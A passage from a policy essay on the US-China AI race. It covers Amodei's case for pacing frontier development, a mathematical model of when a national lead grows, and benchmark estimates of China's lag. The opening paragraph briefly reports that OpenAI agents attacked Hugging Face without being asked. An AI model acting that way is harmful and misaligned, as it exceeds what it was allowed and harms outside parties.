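Dario Amodei's position combines parts of several of these positions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) says the industry must slow the rate at which it makes AI more capable. His reasons are that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

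In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he says democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. His other measures against China, listed in the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, include better protection against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation.

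Amodei in effect treats the lead as time the United States can use to work on safety. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But most of the estimates above put China six or seven months behind. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up once the leader halts, so a one-year halt would use up the entire lead. Slowing down instead would use up the lead more gradually, and followers that copy American models would have less to copy. *America First* suggests that coordination among American companies could therefore slow open models elsewhere and preserve the lead, though it calls this speculation. Without such an effect, Amodei's extra year or two would probably require either a longer lead or China's cooperation.

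IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends preparing for cooperation with China without committing to it. It wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to develop guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

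Critics attack Amodei's plan from opposite directions. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who rejected a slowdown. Kumari (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry puts global AI governance at a crossroads*, cites Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins". *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from Astral Codex Ten, estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%, while America has a tenfold advantage in compute. This is a good answer to people who oppose all safety rules, but a deliberate delay of a year or two would reduce America's lead much more than such rules would.

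Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop alone but thinks Amodei asserts that a Chinese lead would be dangerous without showing that it would be. He asks which capabilities such a lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

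#### The Chinese reply

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an effort to curb China's AI development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from global governance of AI. The offer looks one-sided from Beijing because China would help to slow development while the United States continued to restrict its supply of chips. China would be giving up the chance to catch up if it expected to do so, or accepting a permanent disadvantage if it expected the controls to keep it behind.

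In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization and for sharing technology. Dodge and Hochberg regard this as a way to obtain American technology while slowing the country in the lead. Critics in each country accuse the other of using arms control to improve its own position. Both accusations could be partly true and an agreement could still be worthwhile, since a deal that serves its proposer can also reduce a danger to everyone. But the accusations suggest that China would want any negotiation to include the chip controls, which Amodei, Dodge and Hochberg all want to keep.

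### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much risk of extinction is acceptable or how bad a world led by China would be. Much of it depends on questions that evidence could help to answer:

- Will automated AI research widen the gap, and for how long? A lasting gap would give the leader a reason to reject even Daley's exchange of warnings and the follower a reason to consider sabotage.
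- How long can chip controls preserve the American lead? Dodge and Hochberg's policy needs them to work for years, and the length of the lead also limits how far Amodei's companies could slow down on their own.
- Can a country turn a lead into military power before its rivals respond? If it can't, both racing and sabotage lose much of their purpose.
- Could inspectors or spies discover a secret programme in time? Mutual limits require this, but so does deterrence by sabotage, because a state can't attack a project it hasn't found.
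- Would the United States and China keep an agreement that became more costly each year? Dodge and Hochberg's answer for China relies on its conduct under agreements about trade and on what other countries did under arms treaties, neither of which is a close match for AI.
- How likely are developers to lose control of more capable systems? The higher the risk, the less a country gains by building them first.

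## Under what conditions a lead grows or shrinks

The forces that widen a lead and the forces that narrow it act at the same time, so the outcome depends on which are stronger. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), an economist at the American research organisation RAND, puts most of them into one mathematical model and works out when a lead grows. He says a leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps increasing its initial lead in resources until nothing the follower can feasibly do would restore the balance in time to matter. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, this needn't allow the leader to dominate anyone.

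### The three gaps

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them. The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in capability, measured by how productive each side's technology makes its workers, human or AI. The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how much AI labour each economy uses. The hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in capacity to run AI. All three are logarithms, so a gap of 0 means the two economies are equal, a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and a gap of 1.39 means it has four times as much.

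Each gap changes over time according to its own equation:

growth of Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

growth of Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (any excess of Δz over Δh)

growth of Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

Here Δy is the income gap, and growth is per year. The table explains the other symbols and gives the ranges Sytsma uses in his simulations.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
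| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How the technology gap affects its own growth: negative if diffusion closes it, positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen it | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for deployment, where the gap always tends to close | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much technology improves because of wider deployment | 0 to 1 |
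| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

If investment responds quickly to new opportunities, the income gap is Δx + Δz. A leader with twice the technology and twice the deployment then has four times the income. If investment responds slowly, the income gap takes longer to reach that size, but Sytsma finds that the delay doesn't stop a lead from growing if it would otherwise grow.

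Hardware is scarce in this model when the leader's deployment gap would exceed its hardware gap. The leader then can't use as much AI as it wants, and the hardware gap Δh replaces Δz in the income gap and in what the leader learns from deployment.

### Two ways to diverge without an intelligence explosion

A lead can grow even after the head start is over (φ, ξ and ψ are zero) and while diffusion erodes the technology gap (λx is negative), if the gaps reinforce each other strongly enough.

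With plentiful hardware, the loop runs between technology and deployment. For a given technology gap, the deployment gap stops changing when the push from better technology, ρ × Δx, equals the rate at which the deployment gap closes, −λz × Δz. That happens when Δz = ρ × Δx / (−λz). Putting this into the first equation gives

growth of Δx = (λx + β × ρ / (−λz)) × Δx

The expression in brackets is positive, and the lead grows, when

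β × ρ > λx × λz

The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps. In this derivation, deployment settles before technology changes, but the threshold is the same if both change at once.

With scarce hardware, the leader has to earn more and buy more hardware before it can deploy more AI. The income gap is now Δx + Δh, so the hardware gap grows by μ × Δx + (λh + μ) × Δh. If λh + μ is negative, as it is throughout Sytsma's simulations, the hardware gap settles at μ × Δx / −(λh + μ). The same substitution gives the second condition:

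β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

Sytsma calls the first loop a development flywheel and the second a hardware-reinvestment moat. He also gives illustrative cases with fixed coefficients. In the "scaling wall" case, all the gaps close fast and the feedbacks are weak. The "stable gap" case has moderate values. In the "development flywheel" case, the gaps also close fast, but the feedback between technology and deployment is very strong.

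| Case | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: shrinks | 0.0005 against 0.06: shrinks |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: grows | 0.01 against 0.015: shrinks |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: grows | 0.09 against 0.02: grows |

In the stable-gap case, the shortage of hardware keeps the lead from growing. A leader that kept its hardware gap as large as its deployment gap, by building chips faster or denying them to its rival, would cross the threshold without any change in how AI research works.

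The coefficients behind these thresholds also determine how fast a lead grows or shrinks. In the flywheel case with plentiful hardware, the gap doubles about once a year on the logarithmic scale, so a twofold lead becomes about fourfold after one year and sixteenfold after two. With scarce hardware, each doubling takes about four and a half years. In the stable-gap case with scarce hardware, the gap takes about 32 years to halve. The follower would eventually catch up, but the lead would hardly change during an arms control agreement of five or ten years.

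### When the technology gap feeds itself

If λx is positive, the lead grows whatever the other coefficients are, because a larger technology gap directly speeds up its own growth. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. This condition is harder to meet than Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, because theirs concerns a single programme. For a gap between two programmes to sustain its own growth, acceleration must also widen the gap faster than diffusion narrows it.

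A rough formula connects the two thresholds. Suppose both programmes follow the same path and the technology gap is a gap in algorithmic efficiency, which grows at a rate *g* per year. If *e* is the total elasticity from Cunningham and colleagues' model and diffusion closes a share *d* of the gap each year, then

λx ≈ *g* × (*e* − 1) − *d*

Their estimate so far puts *e* below 1, which makes λx negative even without diffusion. If *e* rose to 1.32, the value at which each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, and efficiency tripled every year, the first term would be about 0.35. Diffusion that closed more than 35% of the gap a year would still keep λx negative. But *g* would rise as research accelerated, while people would leak secrets and change jobs at about the same rate as before, so diffusion that is strong enough today might not be later.

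The economy can also strengthen the feedback. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors, each of which makes the others more productive, and let higher output pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither loop could do so alone. A little automation in other sectors can therefore add to a strong loop in software. In their simple simulation, output goes to infinity within six years with full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere.

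### What happened in the simulations

Nobody knows the values of β and ρ, which have no historical precedent. Sytsma therefore ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each coefficient at random from its range. Each run covered 20 years and gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months.

About 20% of the runs converged, whatever the length of the head start. This follows from the equations, in which the head start sets the initial gaps but doesn't appear in either threshold. Its length does affect how far the other runs diverge. Sytsma highlights runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years. With fast investment, 45.8% of runs reached this point after a three-month head start and 62.0% after a 24-month one. With slow investment, the figures were 38.8% and 58.4%.

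Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. The hardware loop produced 80 of the others, and the loop between deployment and technology produced only two. The second loop rarely produces a gap that large by itself because growing deployment soon runs short of hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's shorter account under the same title, gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

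These shares depend on the range of values Sytsma chose for λx, so they should not be read as probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the range was above zero, and every run with a positive λx diverges. He presents the simulations as a way to explore the model rather than as forecasts.

Sytsma's counts allow a rough correction. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and 78% of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. Someone who accepted all his other ranges but thought a positive λx had only a 10% chance would expect a 100-fold gap in about 13% of runs instead of half. We therefore can't use the simulations to estimate how likely an extreme lead is unless we already have a view on whether technology will reinforce its own growth faster than it spreads.

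A second group of runs makes divergence look more important than it is. More than a quarter of all runs diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, and in these the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages because their gaps are growing. But a follower with three-quarters of the leader's income could still compete in most ways, so they hardly fit his own definition.

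### Whether the follower can stop it

Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. In "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI, for instance through technical standards and rules on government purchasing. The table shows how often the strong version of each policy prevented a 100-fold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

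| Policy | With a positive λx | With a negative λx |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial is effective against the economic loops because it weakens several links at once. A medium version still prevented 67.5% of the extreme gaps where λx was negative, though that figure is based on only about 80 runs.

The low success rate against an intelligence explosion is partly due to how Sytsma defined the policy. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but the positive values of λx go up to 0.50, so the technology gap is still self-reinforcing in most of these runs. An agreement that stopped frontier research in both countries would reduce λx by much more. The 12% success rate applies to a follower acting alone with limited means, so it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion can't be slowed.

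It is also unclear how a real follower would carry out such a policy. Sytsma compares denial to tight controls on advanced chips, but today the leader imposes those on the follower. China would need comparable control over something American developers can't easily replace.

In the simulations, weak early action did better than strong late action. With a positive λx, strong denial worked about 25% of the time when the follower began well before the gap was fivefold. This is partly because a policy that only slows the gap's growth is more likely to keep it below 100-fold for the full 20 years if the gap starts smaller. But a follower that waits for proof that the lead is growing will face a larger gap by the time it acts.

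### How much the result depends on the assumptions

#### The speed of diffusion

Sytsma bases the fastest simulated rate of catch-up, a λx of −0.30, on studies of how quickly research loses its value in other industries. At that rate, half the technology gap closes in 2.3 years. But DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in four months. In Gan's example of a follower six months behind, diffusion closes about 13% of the capability gap each month, which corresponds to a λx of about −1.6, more than five times the fastest simulated rate.

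Gan's figure is an illustration and DeepSeek is one case, but a λx of −1.6 would change Sytsma's results. The stable gap would shrink even with plentiful hardware, because 0.08 is less than 0.24. The development flywheel would still diverge under that condition, but it would converge once hardware became scarce, because 0.09 is less than 0.16. A broader range for diffusion would therefore produce more runs in which the follower catches up.

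The upper limit of λx is no better supported. Sytsma starts from software progress equivalent to doubling compute every six months, a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year, and supposes that automation makes it four times as fast. He then assumes that half of software progress matters to the wider economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up. Multiplying the extra speed by these shares gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53.

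That calculation seems to support a different conclusion, that fast automated research could produce a large gap without the leader's speed advantage growing with its lead. If a leader's research is permanently four times as fast, its lead grows by the same amount each year on a logarithmic scale, which is what φ describes in the equations. A λx of 0.5 implies a stronger effect, in which the leader's extra speed keeps rising in proportion to its lead.

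#### Trade and other countries

The model has only two economies and leaves out trade in goods. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers more than two economies. It starts from the possibility that countries with larger economies will grow faster once AI can do all human work. In its simplest equation, a country that starts with twice its rival's output has five times its rival's output by the time its own has quadrupled.

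Trade weakens this advantage, because the countries left behind can combine their economies. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. According to the essay, the United States could reach that share after a large lead in AI, and the United States and its allies together already have it.

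Forethought finds the argument from diffusion more convincing. The leader's AI would be most valuable in combination with workers and factories, most of which are abroad. If an American system taught German workers to build better robots in a German factory, the new technology would then be in Germany. American companies would compete to make such deals, so stopping them would take a large, coordinated government effort. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only if it made that effort. In Sytsma's terms, λx depends partly on what the leader's government is willing to give up.

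#### One leader in everything

Sytsma gives the same country the head start in technology, deployment and hardware. But in his shorter account, he points out that China is good at deployment and at building infrastructure, so the country with the best models needn't be ahead in everything. His equations can also be applied when the leads are split. In the flywheel case with plentiful hardware, the two loops are equally strong, and the country with the larger combined lead in technology and deployment pulls ahead. A country that was behind in technology could still pull ahead if its lead in deployment were larger than its technology gap. Having better frontier models would then be a poor guide to which country's advantage was growing.

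#### AI that replaces all labour and stays under control

Sytsma's main model assumes that AI can replace human labour in every task. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible. But as long as people remain important to production, additional AI raises output by less, which weakens the feedback loops that run through deployment. Current AI is closer to this case than to full replacement.

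The model also assumes that nobody loses control of AI, so it leaves out one of the main reasons for limiting AI. A growing income gap therefore doesn't by itself mean that the leader is better off racing.

### Which gap should be measured

Whether a lead seems to be growing can depend on the scale used to measure it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one whose spending stays fixed, where both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The paper proves that on any scale with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the gap eventually disappears. On a scale without a limit, the gap disappears only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows very slowly.

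Suppose the follower's AI fails at one step in 1,000 and the leader's at one in 10,000. On tasks of 100 steps, the follower succeeds 90.5% of the time and the leader 99.0%. If both failure rates fall by a factor of 100, the difference in success rates shrinks from 8.5 percentage points to less than 0.1. But the longest task the leader can complete half the time is still ten times as long as the follower's, and the difference in length is much larger than before. The follower would therefore seem to have caught up to people who need only short tasks, but not to people who need very long ones.

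Chip controls only delay the follower if a danger depends on reaching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a weapon. They can preserve a gap for as long as they work when the danger depends on an ability with no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues add that some rewards depend only on who is ahead, as when a government gives a contract to the best model. The leader can then win every time, even with a tiny advantage.

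Sytsma's logarithmic gaps have no upper limit. They suit questions about total income, but two rivals with a large gap on his scale can still be nearly equal in some dangerous capability.

### What would show which regime holds

The speed of AI progress is a poor indicator of whether improvements are compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for disease. When the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, they fade. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. The paper recommends measuring how strongly AI contributes to research, how well improvements carry over to the next model, how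 long each cycle takes, and how much harder further progress becomes.

Laboratories could measure part of this directly by giving some research teams an older model and similar teams a newer one, with the same amount of compute, and comparing what they achieve. METR's researchers are most uncertain about the link between better models and faster algorithmic progress, and they say laboratories could release much more data on it. Estimating λx also requires the speed of diffusion. The time a follower takes to match each new model is useful evidence, but the capability gap can grow even if that time stays constant.

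The other coefficients also correspond to things people could measure:

- **Learning from use (β).** A developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with its customers' records and one without, and compare them.
- **The effect of quality on adoption (ρ).** Changes in use after a better model replaces an older one at the same price would give an estimate.
- **Reinvestment (μ).** Company accounts show how much extra income goes into chips and data centres. Sytsma's range runs from about 0.3% of national income, close to current spending, to 10%, which he compares to wartime mobilisation.
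- **Catch-up in hardware (λh).** The time a follower needs to build chip factories and data centres, or to find substitutes for chips it can't buy, indicates how quickly this gap closes.
- **Scarcity.** If the leader turns customers away or rations its best models, the hardware condition probably applies.

These measurements would have to be precise. In the stable-gap case with scarce hardware, raising μ from 0.05 to 0.065 turns a shrinking lead into a growing one, and so does raising β from 0.2 to a little over 0.3. Near the threshold, two governments with the same data could reasonably disagree about whether the lead was growing or shrinking.

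## How long leads have lasted so far

American AI models have been ahead of Chinese ones for as long as anyone has measured both on the same scale. Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 to the end of 2025 the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

These figures measure lags in calendar time. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher on Epoch's Capabilities Index. It treats scores within one point as equal. The 14-month lag is from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

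The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks covering cyberattacks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose them before it saw any results, and the tasks in two of them aren't public. To combine the results, it borrowed a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model with capability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* is

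1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI finds the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit all the results, then gives each of the five fields equal weight. On the resulting scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, about the same as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the day before V4 Pro, scored 1,260, so its odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times V4 Pro's.

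### Open and closed models

Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones don't, so the lag of open models behind closed ones is a second way to look at the competition between the two countries. Epoch AI first estimated this lag at three months and about seven index points. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and eight points.

These lags seem too short compared with the seven months for China. The open group includes some American models, such as Meta's Llama, which may explain part of the difference, but the main reason is probably that the 2026 estimate counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag rises from four months to six. The eight-point gap also fits the longer figure better, because the best models gain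 14 or 15 points a year and so take between six and seven months to gain eight.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only cyberattacks. It estimates that leading open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025. In one test, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

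Two measurements in one field can't support one technology executive's claim to NDTV that the lag was "collapsing exponentially" and would soon disappear. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag between open and closed models rose slightly over roughly the same period.

### Why the estimates differ

Even for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, published estimates of the lag range from two months to more than eight. DeepSeek's own estimate, in a technical paper quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, falls in the middle.

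| Evidence | American models of similar ability | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores DeepSeek chose to publish | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own judgment | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI's simulated network attack | None as weak; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
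| CAISI's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

#### The choice of tests

DeepSeek and CAISI disagree because they chose different sets of tests. V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests, scoring 90% against GPT-5.5's 96% on graduate-level science questions and 97% against 100% on one set of mathematics problems. It was far behind on CAISI's private software test (44% against 78%) and on abstract puzzles that the public can't see (46% against 79%). DeepSeek doesn't seem to have misreported its scores, since CAISI repeated the science test and got the same result.

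Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by training on material that resembles it. Epoch AI thinks the developers of open models do this more aggressively, which would make its own estimates of their lag too short. The blogger gleech gives the example of Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, whose score fell by eight points on new questions. But SPAR (2026), a student research project, compared 194 pairs of scores and found that developers' own figures were on average five percentage points above independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. It also found that the measured lead varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

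#### The choice of dates

Even with a single index, the lag depends on when one starts counting. V4 Pro and GPT-5 have nearly the same score in Epoch AI's data, 149.7 and 150.0. V4 Pro came out eight and a half months after GPT-5, but only five months after Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model that was clearly better than GPT-5. The longer figure measures how long China took to match a particular model, and the shorter one measures how long ago the United States was last at China's present level.

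Release dates also don't show what models companies have in their laboratories. According to the blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. The blogger thinks American companies also test their models for safety more thoroughly than Chinese companies do, which might add another month to the true lag. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, and outsiders don't know when the companies finished them. If AI speeds up AI research, these internal dates matter more than the public ones, because a company can use a model for research before releasing it.

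### Kimi K3 and the claim that the lead has gone

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 convinced many people that China had caught up with America in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models at designing web pages. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models on a mixture of tests, put it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought the model had disproved the "conventional wisdom" that China was six to eight months behind (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*).

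Kimi K3 did less well on harder problems. It solved about 39% of the most difficult problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, while some American models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how well it carried out cyberattacks in tests by the British and American institutes. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained the ability to run their own code on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

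The institutes called these results preliminary and didn't convert them into months. Scaling01 estimated the lag in general ability at about one and a half months using the Artificial Analysis ranking, but at 4.4 to 5.3 months using an estimate of Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index. Another blogger, thezvi, guessed six months in *On Kimi K3* and thought the lag was at least four. Kimi K3 therefore probably shortened the lag, but it caught up only in some kinds of work. A government worried about cyberattacks should care much more about the 41 software flaws than about web design.

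#### Scores that squeeze differences together

In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an even smaller gap. DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench leaderboard, and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Stanford's 2026 AI Index also concluded from benchmark percentages that the gap had "effectively closed".

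Percentages make a lead look smaller as both scores approach 100. On the science questions in CAISI's test, V4 Pro was only six points behind GPT-5.5 but gave two and a half times as many wrong answers. Comparing the odds of success instead, as CAISI and scaling01 do, corrects some of this distortion. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, and so does a rise from 90% to about 93%. The LiveBench scores, 81.1 and 83.4, are close in odds too. But the fall from 15% to 3% exaggerates how much ground China gained, and one leaderboard can't show whether the two models are equally close on tasks it leaves out.

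By late November the reports had reversed again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites an Epoch AI figure of six to seven months for the gap between Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and a Mozilla estimate of three to six months. He suggests that export controls and the American campaign against distillation could lengthen the lag to nine months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months. These numbers agree well, but several published estimates, including scaling01's, rely on Epoch AI's index, so they would share any error in it.

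Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks Americans give too much weight to selected signs that China is winning. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet throughout that time people have described China as catching up. Each new Chinese model matches what was recently the best in the world, which makes it easy to forget that the best models have since improved.

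### Turnover among the leaders

Companies lose the lead far more often than countries do. GPT-4 was at the top of Epoch AI's index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The longest lead since then was that of OpenAI's o1, which lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

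Those changes were between models, often from the same company, as when OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced its o3-pro. Going by the models that set records on the index, ten of the 17 changes moved the lead from one company to another. The count is eight without Claude Opus 4.6, which led for less than a day because OpenAI released a slightly better model on the same date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the only companies involved, so the lead never passed from one country to another.

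How long a lead lasts therefore depends on whether a company or a country holds it. A company that pauses alone for three months should expect an American competitor to pass it. If all the American companies paused together, China would need longer to catch up, since no Chinese model has yet topped this index. Rivalry among the American companies may also help preserve the national lead, because whenever one stalls, another is only weeks behind.

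### The same lag can hide a larger gap

A seven-month lag is a larger gap in capability when AI is improving faster. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about eight index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Seven months of progress was less than five points at the old rate and is almost nine at the new one.

Task length makes the difference easier to picture. METR measures how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It originally found that this length doubled about every seven months, but scaling01 estimates that it has recently doubled about every four months for software work. The table shows how many times longer the leader's tasks would be than the follower's.

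| Calendar lag | Task length doubles every 7 months | Task length doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5x | 2x |
| 7 months | 2x | 3.4x |
| 8 months | 2.2x | 4x |
| 10 months | 2.7x | 5.7x |

If the follower is seven months behind and task length doubles at the slower rate, the follower could do four-hour tasks when the leader could do eight-hour ones. At the faster rate, the follower could only do tasks of about two hours and twenty minutes.

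The leader's advantage can grow even as the lag in months shrinks. UK AISI's two ranges for the lag have midpoints of eight months for most of 2025 and five and a half months for 2026. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four over the same period, the leader's advantage would have risen from 2.2x to 2.6x. This is only an illustration, because UK AISI didn't measure the lag in this way. thezvi makes the same point about Kimi K3, saying it was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now".

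### Whether a steady lead will stay steady

The American lead over China in AI has lasted so far, but it has not clearly grown. In Epoch AI's data, the best American model was about eight points ahead of the best Chinese one in both December 2025 and June 2026, and each country's best score rose by between six and seven points between those dates. The lead was about five points in August 2025, but each score has a margin of error of several points, so the increase since then may not be real.

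People who said after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 that China had drawn level were wrong about general ability. The large American advantage in chips has also not yet produced the lead of years that some people predicted. In April 2026 Chris McGuire suggested in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the lead might be widening, because American companies were using AI to develop their next models. Later measurements don't clearly support him, since they show a lead of about four to seven months, much as earlier ones did.

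A constant time lag doesn't rule out compounding, because the gap in capability can still grow. Whether progress at the frontier is speeding up is better evidence. It hadn't sped up recently on Epoch AI's index, which Epoch AI describes as rising in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year.

Most of that line covers a period when people still did nearly all the research. According to Anthropic, Claude led almost none of the company's research until early 2026. If automated research widens the lead, the effect would have had only a few months to appear, and estimates of the lead differ by more than that depending on the method. Chinese developers could also query most of the best American models throughout this period, but they may not be able to query models that companies keep for their own research.

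Mythos Preview offers an early test of how long leads last. UK AISI found that the model was one of the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began testing, and warned that its estimates of how far open models lag don't predict whether those models will repeat such jumps. Scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index and projected when a Chinese model would reach the same score. The trend for all Chinese models gave March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch, with a range from late December 2026 to June 2027. The steeper trends of Moonshot and Z.ai gave late December 2026, a little under nine months after the launch. If no Chinese model has reached 161 by the summer of 2027, the lag will have grown well beyond its recent average. If one reaches it on schedule, we will still need to know how far the leading American models, released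 or not, have advanced by then.

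## Whether a lead in AI becomes military power

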